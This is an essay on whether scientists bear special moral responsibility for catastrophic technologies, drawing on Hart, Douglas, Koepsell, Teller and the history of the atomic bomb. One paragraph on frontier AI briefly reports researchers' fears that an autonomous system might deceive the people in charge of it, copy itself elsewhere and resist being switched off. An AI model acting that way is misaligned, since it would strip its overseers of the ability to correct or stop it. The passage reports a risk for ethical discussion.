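# The special moral responsibility of scientists and technologists for catastrophic technologies

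## What does it mean to call scientists specially responsible?

Scientists and engineers have created a few technologies that could kill millions of people, and some of them have come to think they owe the world something for this reason. The idea that they bear a special moral responsibility, one that people in other occupations do not share, became prominent after physicists built the first atomic bomb in the 1940s. Biologists took it up in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes between organisms. In the 2020s it entered a public dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the people who build the most powerful AI systems say such systems could kill everyone. The philosopher Deborah G. Johnson, in her encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, asks whether scientists must stop, or speak out, when they think their own or their colleagues' work is too risky.

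People who answer differently often mean different things by "responsible", so the word needs some sorting before the arguments start.

### The drunken captain

In the 1960s, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone on board. On his last voyage he was drunk every night, the ship sank, and he was responsible for its loss. Some people thought he was insane, but doctors judged him responsible for his actions. He insisted that unusually bad winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the lives and property lost, and he is still morally responsible for the deaths.

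Hart found four senses of the word in this story. Role responsibility means the duties a person has because of a position or a task taken on. The captain had to look after his ship from the day he took command, whether or not anything went wrong. Causal responsibility means having brought an event about. A storm can be responsible in this sense, and so can a person who did nothing wrong, such as the driver in Johnson's example who has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and causes a crash. Liability responsibility means having to pay, make amends or take the punishment. It too can fall on someone blameless, as when a company must compensate customers for a defective product although it took every precaution. Capacity responsibility, the sense the doctors had in mind, is the ability to understand, reason about and control what one is doing.

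Suppose a virologist alters a flu virus and the virus escapes from her laboratory. "She was responsible" could mean that her work started the outbreak, that containment was her job, that she should answer for the damage, or that she was in her right mind. Some of these can be true while others are false. For example, containment may have been a safety officer's job, and the university may be the one that has to pay.

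Role responsibility is the hardest of Hart's senses to apply to scientists, because nobody appoints a physicist to look after humanity the way a shipping line appoints a captain and tells him what he is in charge of. Hart himself used "role" loosely, as Karin Boxer explains in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will carry the food and the other the maps, each has a role in his sense. Boxer would also count being a moral agent as a role, since every normal adult has lifelong charge of his or her own conduct. Scientists share that responsibility with everyone else. Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, argues instead that responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power, not on a person's mental capacities. On that view, the director of a weapons laboratory has a clear role responsibility, but it is much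 less clear that a junior researcher there has one.

### Blame for the past, duties about the future

In Hart's story, the captain's responsibility before the wreck consisted of the things he had to do, while afterwards it concerned what he deserved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* draws a similar distinction between "prospective" and "retrospective" responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair harm, whereas culpability is how much blame a person deserves for a wrong or for imposing a risk on others.

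Duty and blame usually go together. People blame a captain for a wreck, for example, because they assume he could have prevented it by taking his duties seriously. But a person can have a duty without being to blame. In a standard example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think the customer owes the shopkeeper something, even though the slip was an innocent accident. An inventor might likewise have a duty to help repair the harm an invention causes, even if making it was not blameworthy.

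People can agree on every fact about what someone did and still disagree about blame, because they disagree about what that person ought to have done. Someone who regards voluntary euthanasia as mercy will not condemn the doctor whom another observer calls a murderer. Similarly, the builders of a dangerous machine deserve credit if careful people ought to build it before careless people do, but blame if nobody ought to build it.

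The legal philosopher Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that writers on responsibility, including Hart, have focused too much on blame. For him, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to answer the question "Why did you do that?", and a person can answer it with a justification or an excuse. Someone who offers a justification claims to have done the right thing, all things considered, as when a weapons physicist argues that the bomb was necessary to win a war. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was not justified but gives good reasons for having been so frightened, angry or confused. The physicist would be offering an excuse if he said that fear of the enemy distorted his judgement, as it would have distorted anyone's. Anyone who defends the builders of dangerous technologies with an excuse therefore concedes that they should not have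 built them.

### When does a person deserve blame?

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. Before blaming John, one would want to know whether he was aware of what the button did, what made pressing it wrong, what might happen as a result, and the option of leaving it alone.

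Philosophers disagree about how precisely John must have foreseen the result to be responsible for it. Some hold that he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, and others that it is enough if he believed someone might get hurt. The difference matters a great deal for inventors, because few of them could describe in advance the particular disaster their work might lead to, but many could have said that it might lead to some disaster. Most writers hold people responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen, so failing to imagine exactly how a disaster would happen is a rather weak excuse.

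Responsibility does not require certainty either. The same article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Dorfman, who buys arsenic to poison his wife from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. Given the chemist's reputation, Dorfman does not strictly know that the powder is arsenic, but it is, and it kills her. He seems just as guilty as if a laboratory had confirmed what the powder was. By the same reasoning, people who believe that their work puts millions of lives at risk cannot excuse themselves merely by saying that nobody knows for sure.

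Ignorance, then, sometimes excuses people, but they can also be to blame for being ignorant. John, for example, may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that causes a person's own later ignorance a "benighting act". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a pilot who begins to take off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked, is still on. She is to blame for the botched take-off if she is to blame for not knowing about the lock.

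Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of when people are to blame for their ignorance. Volitionists say they are to blame only if they were aware at some point that they ought to find out more, and did not. Attributionists say they are to blame whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Volitionists accept that their view makes blame rare, because people seldom neglect an inquiry while fully aware that this is wrong. On their view, a scientist who never considered how others might misuse her results could escape blame, while a colleague who worried about misuse and carried on could not. Critics object that people could then protect themselves by not thinking, which seems a good objection. On the attributionist view, the first scientist's failure to think about misuse may itself be what she did wrong.

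Both control and knowledge come in degrees, and blame varies with them. People blame someone who gives in to a threat, but less than if there had been no threat. An engineer working under a manager's orders usually has some control over a project, but the head of the company has far more. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, notes that people take such differences of degree for granted in everyday life.

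The *Model Penal Code*, a template that American states have used in writing their criminal laws, provides a four-level scale that can be used to grade knowledge. *The Essence of Culpability*, a chapter on the theory behind the levels, explains that they run from purpose, the most culpable, down to negligence, the least.

| State of mind | What it requires | The virologist |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She acts in order to cause the harm | She releases the virus to kill people |
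| Knowledge | She is aware that the harm is practically certain | She releases it for some other reason, aware that people will almost certainly die |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She knows the air filters leak and carries on |
| Negligence | She should be aware of such a risk but is not | She never thinks to have the filters checked |

The serious charges against scientists are recklessness and negligence, since hardly anyone accuses them of wanting a catastrophe. A person is reckless if they consciously take a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A defender can contest each of these elements, and whether a risk is justifiable depends partly on the purpose of the work. Surgeons knowingly take substantial risks with their patients' lives but are not reckless, because the operation is worth the risk and the patient has agreed to it. Someone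 charged with recklessness over a dangerous technology can similarly reply that the danger is smaller than critics suppose, or that the benefits justify it. Moral blame also covers more conduct than most criminal convictions do, since a person who exposes others to a chance of harm (which philosophers call risk imposition) may have wronged them even if, by luck, the harm never comes.

### Duties that only some people have

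Some duties, such as the duty not to kill innocent people, bind everyone. Philosophers call these natural duties. A special obligation, in the broad sense, is a duty that only some people have, because of what they did, know, can do or agreed to.

Many philosophers use the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* illustrates the difference with a drinker in a bar who sees someone slip poison into a stranger's glass. He must warn her, and if nobody else saw it, he is the only person who must. But his duty is still the ordinary duty to help people in danger, and anyone else who had been in his seat and seen the poisoning would have had it too. If he has instead promised a friend to remind her that she gave up alcohol for Lent, the promise is part of the reason he has the duty, and a bystander who happened to know about her vow would not owe her the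 reminder. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) traces special obligations to an agent's identity, relationships or past conduct.

Scientists might have extra duties in either way. A chemist who notices that a common industrial compound could serve as a nerve agent is like the drinker in the bar. She knows something others do not, and much of her duty passes to the authorities once they also know it and can act on it. A chemist who invented the compound has done something no bystander did, and he arguably still owes something after everyone else has learned of the danger.

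Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would deny any deep difference between these two chemists. In their view, everyone has the same basic duty to bring about the best results, and people ought to do different things only because their situations differ. The inventor then has extra work to do only while he is well placed to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even philosophers who reject consequentialism have trouble saying exactly where being well placed ends and having a special status begins.

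Familiar special obligations are owed to particular people, such as a child, a friend or a client. A scientist's duty to keep an invention from killing millions would instead be owed to nearly everyone alive, and perhaps to people not yet born. It would be special because only a few people bear it.

### Catastrophic technologies

A catastrophic technology is a technology whose use, misuse or failure could kill millions of people or end humanity. A technology can meet this definition without having hurt anyone yet.

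Nuclear weapons are the oldest of these technologies. Governments commissioned them, and their makers knew they were building weapons. A large nuclear war could kill millions of people within hours, and it could start by mistake. Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that someone has altered, for instance to make them spread more easily. The people who do this work are often trying to understand disease or prepare vaccines. It is called dual-use research because it is meant for good ends but its results could also be used to do great harm. A modified virus could escape by accident, or someone could release it deliberately. Advanced AI is a product that hundreds of millions of people use for ordinary purposes, and the catastrophe its critics fear lies in the future. The makers' position differs in each case, and it is easier to say what a bomb designer should have foreseen than what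 an AI researcher should foresee.

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models of their time. Their engineers adjust billions of numbers in a computer program until it predicts text and other data well, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They do not write its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict it. Some staff do capability research, which makes the systems more powerful, and others do safety research, which aims to keep them under control and harmless. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes what worries these researchers. Criminals or terrorists could use AI to design biological weapons. A system that can act on its own might deceive the people in charge of it, copy itself elsewhere and resist being switched off. If AI systems take over the work of improving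 AI, progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or stop. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, if they built one without much better methods of making it do what they intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

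Calling the creators of catastrophic technologies specially responsible may mean that they have duties to prevent or repair harm that other people don't have. Or it may mean that, if things go wrong, they deserve more blame than the users, officials and voters who also played a part. One can accept either claim and reject the other. A scientist who has many extra duties and fulfils them all deserves no blame for a disaster that happens anyway. But even without extra duties, a scientist could deserve a great deal of blame for breaking the ordinary duty not to endanger other people's lives without good reason.

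## Why might creators have duties that other people lack?

If the creators of catastrophic technologies have a special obligation, it must come from something they did, know, can do, accepted or gained. Writers have proposed all of these grounds, often several at once, but the arguments for them are separate and have different weaknesses.

### Five possible grounds

The simplest argument is that anyone who brings something into existence ought to attend to what it does to other people, and scientists bring discoveries and inventions into existence. The mathematician Michael Atiyah argued this way in a 1997 lecture, when he was president of the Pugwash Conferences, an organisation of scientists that works against nuclear weapons. "If you create something, you should be concerned with the consequences," he said, and he thought this applied to making discoveries as much as to having children.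 The physicist Joseph Rotblat quotes him with approval in *The social conscience of scientists* (1999).

An inventor is only partly like a parent, because parents owe most of their duties to the child, whereas an inventor would owe them to the people the invention might hurt. Someone who breeds a dangerous dog is a closer match. The breeder must keep the dog behind a fence even if the neighbours know more about dogs, and his duty does not obviously end when he sells it to a careless buyer.

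It is less clear that scientists create their discoveries. In 1948, *Time* magazine quoted the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman on whether physicists should feel guilty about the atomic bomb: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there" (quoted in Mahmoud Jalloh, *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, 2024). Uranium atoms could split long before anyone noticed. Discoverers do give other people knowledge of a fact, which can matter a great deal, but the argument from creation is still stronger for a bomb than for the physics behind it. Atiyah's principle also leaves open how much a creator has to do, since being "concerned" could mean anything from reading the newspapers to giving up a career.

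Atiyah also argued from foresight. Scientists understand the technical problems better than most politicians and citizens do, so they can help to solve them and warn of dangers. According to Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* (1997), he told a London meeting that this makes scientists' responsibility greater than the average citizen's. Rotblat's *Beware the diabolical in the sublime* (2001) repeats his line "Knowledge brings responsibility." The argument is that anyone who sees a grave danger hidden from others should tell them, unless doing so would demand too great a sacrifice, and that scientists often see the dangers of their own field first.

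A duty that comes from knowing about a danger is hard to deny, but it has little to do with creating anything, since a drinker who sees someone poison a glass in a bar has the same duty. It also requires scientists only to warn, and perhaps to advise, not to stop their work.

The argument from power supports more demanding duties. People who can prevent a great harm without unreasonable sacrifice ought to do so, and the makers of a technology can often prevent harms that others cannot. Scientific American's *Scientists' powers and ways they shouldn't use them* compares scientists to Spider-Man, with training, laboratory equipment and the ability to find things out as their powers. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whose book the article draws on, concludes that scientists must not do research that puts people at unjustified risk or seriously endangers the environment. Rotblat also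 counts fame as a power, and thinks Nobel laureates should be more involved in public affairs because people listen to them.

However, people other than creators also have power. A laboratory director has much more than a doctoral student, and a government minister may have more than either without having invented anything. Whether one researcher has any power also depends on whether she is replaceable, meaning that somebody else would do the same work if she refused.

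Another argument treats science as a bargain. In *On Genies and Bottles*, the philosopher David Koepsell (2009) argues that scientists are beholden to the public because they work mostly with public money and in relative freedom. On this view, anyone who accepts a benefit on condition of taking care owes that care, and scientists have accepted money and freedom from control on this condition. Atiyah argued more practically that if scientists lose the public's trust, voters can cut their funding or impose harmful rules, so scientists had better control themselves. This reason depends on self-interest, so it would disappear if nobody were watching.

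A different problem with the moral version is that nobody wrote down the terms of the bargain. A government that pays for research may want knowledge, cures, jobs or weapons. In *Science in a farewell to arms*, Atiyah (1996) thought that the military-industrial complex had compromised scientists, so he presumably did not believe that government money always makes them careful.

The last ground is profit, which seems to enlarge a duty that something else has to establish. People who gain by exposing others to danger ought to bear the cost of keeping them safe, and some creators of dangerous technologies gain a great deal. But suppose two engineers design equally unsafe dams, one for a large fee and the other as a volunteer. Both should have checked their calculations, so the fee cannot have created that duty. The fee does make it harder for the paid engineer to plead that checking was too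 expensive, and it is a reason to make him pay for repairs. Shrader-Frechette also says that scientists should not unjustly turn public resources into private profit, but that objection is about unfair gain and would apply even to perfectly safe research.

### Heather Douglas: no exemption for scientists

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, reaches a demanding conclusion without relying on any of these grounds. She starts from everyone's ordinary duty not to be reckless or negligent, and asks whether being a scientist exempts anyone from it.

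Taking on a role usually adds duties without removing any. A new parent acquires duties to the child but must still drive carefully. Douglas discusses an exception, the defence lawyer, who need not report a client's past crimes although other people should report what they know. This exception works because the legal system gives the job of uncovering crime to someone else. For scientists to have a similar exemption, either knowledge must be so valuable that nothing else counts against it, or someone else must take on the moral duties they are excused from.

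Knowledge is not valuable enough to override every other moral concern. Testing chemicals on children would be an excellent way to learn how the chemicals affect the human body, but nobody would volunteer their children for it. Outsiders also cannot make all the moral decisions for scientists. They can regulate a finished technology to some extent, but scientists make many important choices while adjusting their methods and interpreting their data, and a published paper may not mention these choices. Research also explores unfamiliar subjects, where only the people doing it may see what could go wrong. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, for example, physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe, one of the project's physicists, studied the question and concluded that this could not happen. Douglas doubts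 that anybody outside the project could have raised the worry or settled it.

Society could, in theory, appoint other people to weigh the foreseeable consequences of scientists' work. They would have to follow each project at every stage, with the authority to change it, whereas an ethics committee usually reviews a study once. This would leave scientists very little freedom. So Douglas concludes that scientists can either weigh the consequences themselves or give up their autonomy to people who will.

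She accepts that scientists can share part of the burden with others. She does not claim that weighing consequences will often lead them to abandon a project, since they will often find a safer way to do it. She also denies that the duty comes from the power of science, though that power makes it more urgent. A scientist has the same duty as a driver, who must take care not to run people over, but a scientist can do far more damage and usually works in unfamiliar territory.

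Douglas judges how much scientists should have foreseen by the legal standard of what a reasonable person would have thought of. She believes this standard is easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because they belong to close-knit communities that constantly discuss what their results might lead to, so one can check what a competent colleague would have foreseen. This seems right for a mature field, but in a new one the colleagues may all share the same blind spot, and then none of them would be at fault under this standard.

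### The case for leaving it to others

Douglas uses Bridgman as an example of the view she rejects. In his essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947), he wrote that in accepting the challenge of understanding nature, "man can dare to accept no handicaps". If he meant that knowledge is worth any harm, he was wrong. He may have meant only that science could not work properly if scientists had to answer for its results, and that everyone would lose more than they gained.

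Jalloh thinks a better reading is that Bridgman saw science as something an individual does, an attempt to understand the world with complete intellectual honesty, in which only values that serve understanding belong. A physicist deciding whether a measurement is correct should not ask whether the answer is good for world peace. But the physicist is also a citizen and may choose to take on other responsibilities, as Bridgman did. He measured how uranium and plutonium behave under great pressure for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and his kind of work contributed to the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Before the 1946 nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to Bethe about the possibility of the ocean exploding. He was more worried that the ocean would not explode and the public would later learn how weak the scientists' safety argument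 had been. People might then suppress science altogether, whereas if the ocean exploded, nobody would be left to object.

On this reading, Bridgman objected to other people forcing responsibility on scientists, not to scientists accepting it freely. His argument is persuasive about what should count as evidence but much weaker about which projects to take on, because a scientist is also a citizen and still has a citizen's duties while doing research. Douglas would agree, since she too thinks scientists have this duty as human beings. She and Bridgman still disagree about whether moral considerations may enter the research itself and whether a scientist is free to decline the responsibility.

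Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for the hydrogen bomb, defended a division of labour in a 1950 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that scientists' job is to find out how the laws of nature work and how people can use them, while the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb and whether to use it. There is a serious democratic argument for this view, because a physicist who keeps a weapon from his country when he thinks it should not have one is deciding for 150 million people who never chose him. His knowledge of physics does not make him good at foreign policy, and a panel of leading bomb physicists had told the government in 1945 that they had no special competence in political questions.

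J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, also doubted how much scientists could do. In his lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he said that no scientist can work out what his research will eventually do for people, and that taking responsibility for its results had always been ineffective and at worst gave scientists an excuse to meddle in subjects they knew nothing about. But he also said that physicists had "known sin", so he evidently did not think these points cleared them of all blame.

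Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, examines the best arguments for letting researchers ignore the uses of their work. The uncertainty of those uses is a poor reason to ignore them. A government deciding whether to sell arms to rebels in a civil war cannot predict where the weapons will end up, but nobody thinks it may therefore ignore the question. A better argument is that dividing the work is more efficient. Shopkeepers may undercut their rivals without worrying about the harm to them, because governments regulate the market for the common good. Specialist agencies could likewise assess the dangers of research, which would avoid duplicated effort and give the job to people who are good at it.

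He finds two problems with this. The agencies mostly do not exist, so scientists cannot leave the job to them. Even if they did exist, it would be foolish to tell scientists never to think about misuse, because a quick check in the rare cases of clear and severe danger takes little effort and could prevent a disaster. Scientists may therefore be entitled to ignore the uses of most research, but not the uses of catastrophic technologies.

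Teller's democratic argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that scientists should not secretly overrule an elected government. But voters cannot decide sensibly about dangers that nobody has explained to them, so leaving the decision to voters increases scientists' duty to explain those dangers. And a physicist who openly declines to work on a bomb does not overrule the government, which can still look for other physicists.

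### Individuals or groups?

Koepsell wants individual scientists to go further than checking for misuse and sometimes refuse to investigate at all. He borrows from the rules for research on human subjects, which in the United States rest on the Belmont Report's three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (acting for people's good) and justice. Ethics committees apply these principles to the volunteers in a study, but no committee applies them to people outside the study whom the research might kill. Koepsell sees no good reason to stop at the volunteers, and proposes that scientists treat all of humanity as their research subject.

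Koepsell does not want regulators to police curiosity, but people can act wrongly even where the law should leave them alone. He thinks a scientist's duties grow as she moves from musing about something horrible to planning it and carrying it out. His example is ice-nine, a form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and freezes any other water it touches, so a single crystal could end life on Earth. In his view, a scientist who suspected that ice-nine was possible should leave it as a theory.

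Koepsell rejects the usual reply that someone will make the discovery eventually, so people with good intentions should make it first. He calls this the "eventual" fallacy because it would justify research into anything. He accepts that rivals sometimes matter, however, and suggests a rough test. Research into a great danger is permissible only if L + P > R, where L is the likelihood that others will independently make the discovery and use it, P is the potential benefit of investigating now, and R is the risk.

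| | L | P | L + P | R | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-nine | 99 | 0 | 99 | 100 | No |
| Smallpox research today | 70 | 10 | 80 | 90 | No |

Koepsell offers the numbers as illustrations and calls the calculation crude. A worse fault is that it adds a likelihood to a benefit, so research can pass the test while protecting hardly anybody. If rivals were certain to make ice-nine (L = 100) and studying it would do almost no good (P = 1), the rule would still allow the research. Koepsell's reasoning in words is better than his formula. He reasons that a rival's progress is a reason to start work only if starting now would help to protect people.

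Vincenzo Politi, in *The collective responsibilities of science*, argues that scientists' duties fall primarily on research groups rather than individuals, and that groups should divide them among their members. No single researcher has the time and skill to produce knowledge, talk to the public and consider every social effect, and a junior one has little power to change anything. He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephanie Collins, in which a swimmer is drowning and only a motorboat can reach him. It takes several people to launch the boat and pull him in, and only one of the sunbathers on the beach, Laura, knows how a rescue works. She gives everyone a task, and together they save him.

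When a research team gives a task to one member, the others still have a duty to check that it is being done, and to act if it isn't. Politi worries about laboratories that hire an ethicist and leave the ethics to her, and suggests that research teams write their own policies on who does what. He is mainly concerned with the duty to steer research towards good ends and says less about preventing harm, but the arrangement would suit both purposes.

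A group can have duties of this kind only if it has some way of making decisions, as a company does and the world's AI researchers, taken together, do not. If a laboratory never discusses the dangers of its work, its members cannot excuse themselves by saying that the duty belonged to the laboratory. Someone has to start the discussion, just as someone on a beach has to start organising a rescue when a swimmer is in trouble.

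### The theorist, the weapon designer and the AI researcher

Three imaginary people make good test cases. A theorist publishes an abstract result in nuclear physics, and twenty years later strangers use it to build a bomb. A weapon designer develops warheads for an elected government. A researcher at a frontier AI company makes its next model more capable, although she believes, like some of her colleagues, that such systems could one day kill everyone.

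| Ground | Theorist | Weapon designer | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Weak, since others built the bomb | Strong | Strong, but shared with many colleagues |
| Foresight | None until a use comes into view | Strong | Strong for the general danger, weaker for the details |
| Power | Little after publication | Can refuse, or make the weapon safer | Depends on her rank |
| Public money and freedom | Supports honest, careful work | Cuts both ways, as the public paid for a weapon | Little public money, much freedom |
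| Profit | Usually none | A salary | Often large |

The theorist bears relatively little responsibility because the uses of a discovery can be hard to foresee. Marie Curie once reminded an audience that nobody knew radium would be useful in hospitals when she and her colleagues discovered it, and harmful uses can be just as hard to predict. If the theorist later realises that her result makes a bomb possible, she acquires a duty to warn someone who can act. Rotblat adds that applications used to follow discoveries by decades and now often follow at once, so fewer theorists can say they did not know how their work would be used.

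The weapon designer cannot make that plea, because a warhead is designed to kill people. Teller's argument helps him more than it helps the others, since an elected government asked for the weapon and he has not usurped anyone's decision. But the government may have decided badly, and he could resign. His best defence is that the weapon is justified, perhaps because it deters a worse war. To make that defence, he has to weigh the consequences, as Heather Douglas says he should.

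An AI researcher can have a creator's duties even though nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, just as the dog breeder can have them without having designed his dog's temper. Teller's argument hardly excuses her, because companies have mostly decided for themselves which models to train. Heather Douglas's choice fits these companies well. If they want to keep that freedom, they and their staff must weigh the dangers themselves. The researcher is one of hundreds, which reduces both her part in creating the model and her power over it, but she should still check that somebody in the company is weighing the danger and has the authority to act. A safety researcher at the same company who knows as much as she does should check too.

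Of the five grounds, only creation applies to people because they made the technology. It covers the weapon designer and the AI researcher but barely applies to the theorist, and it still holds after the danger has become common knowledge. Foresight and power are also good grounds, but they extend to regulators, rival scientists and former employees who are well placed to help. Public money and profit can strengthen a duty but not establish one, and profit can strengthen the duties of investors as well as researchers. The ordinary duty to take care covers everyone, although it requires little of a theorist who could not have foreseen the bomb.

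## What did the atomic bomb scientists think they owed?

While the physicists were still building the atomic bomb, they had to work out, mostly in secret, what they owed the world. They left good records of their reasoning, including a petition, a ballot and two committee reports, written five days apart, that gave the American government opposite advice.

### Szilard tries to keep fission quiet

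In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus. A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, and if the split releases two or more new neutrons, these can split more nuclei. A lump of uranium could then give off an enormous amount of energy in about a millionth of a second. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, had worried about such a chain reaction for five years. He had patented the idea in 1934 and then assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

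In early 1939 nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, but several laboratories could find out within weeks. Szilard asked them not to publish the answer. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. As Szilard later told the story, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

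Szilard's plan to withhold results needed every laboratory to agree. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was making the same measurements, refused, and this defeated the plan. He answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had news of related work. In April 1939 his group published an estimate of more than three neutrons per fission, and within days German physicists were writing to their government about uranium.

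Secrecy worked better the following year, when American physicists voluntarily began to hold back papers on fission. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, decided it was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

By then Szilard had decided that silence would not be enough. In the summer of 1939, within six months of asking physicists to keep quiet, he helped draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb and asked the government to take up the subject. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Both times, Szilard wanted to stop Hitler from being the only person with a bomb.

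### Rotblat leaves

Many of the scientists who joined the project reasoned as Szilard did. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* describes their rationale as deterrence: if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of immediate retaliation would stop him from using it. Rotblat, a Pole then working in Liverpool, came to this view reluctantly. In his 1985 memoir, quoted in The Independent, he compared his first reaction to that of someone ignoring the early symptoms of a fatal disease. He had been afraid that somebody would build the bomb, but it had not occurred to him that he might do it himself.

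This justification holds only if the Germans are building a bomb, and anyone who carries on when they are not needs a different reason. Germany had practically abandoned its project by 1942, but the Allies did not know this, so for about two years the scientists acted on a reasonable mistake.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, Rotblat describes how his reason for working on the bomb ceased to hold. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Los Alamos house where Rotblat was staying and remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt this aim was a betrayal of an ally. He also reasoned that if the Americans, with all their resources, were taking so long, the Germans could hardly be ahead. In the biography *Joseph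 Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed for several more months because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave.

The security officers at Los Alamos then produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the file was full of fabrications, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, moved into medical physics and later campaigned against nuclear weapons.

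Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. His departure cannot have persuaded anyone at the time, because nobody was allowed to hear his reason. He ended his own part in building the bomb, which is a real achievement, but he did not slow its development.

Rotblat wondered for the rest of his life why the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists would discuss the bomb's use only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their worries until peacetime. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought all these people together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

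Rotblat pieced this together from conversations over forty years, and he may have been too hard on his colleagues. News about Germany reached them unevenly. A group of scientists in Chicago wrote in June 1945 that they had feared a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe. If that is true, their original reason for working lasted five months longer than Rotblat's. Rotblat also wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not promise to behave any better if the same situation arose again.

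### The advice of June and July 1945

Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready, but Japan was still fighting. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and advisers, concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a target of military significance. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, told his staff what the committee had concluded. A committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, wrote a reply within days.

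Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, claimed no authority on national or international policy. They felt obliged to speak because they were "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They also thought that scientists could no longer disclaim direct responsibility for what others did with their discoveries. Science had often been able to supply a defence against the earlier weapons it had made possible, but it could promise no adequate defence against the atomic bomb.

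Their argument against a surprise attack was mostly about what would happen after the war:

1. The United States could not keep the secret for more than a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts, and it could not corner the world's uranium.
2. Having more bombs than an enemy would not protect American cities from a sudden attack.
3. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and an agreement depended on trust.
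4. Few nations would trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and then released it without warning.

The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use it with the approval of the United Nations and of the American public. If international control was hopeless, the report argued, the United States would do better to keep the bomb hidden and extend its lead, because an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome that lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

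This was a good forecast, but it made the case for restraint depend on diplomacy. A reader who thought an early surrender would save more lives than a treaty could accept nearly every factual claim in the report and still want to bomb Japan.

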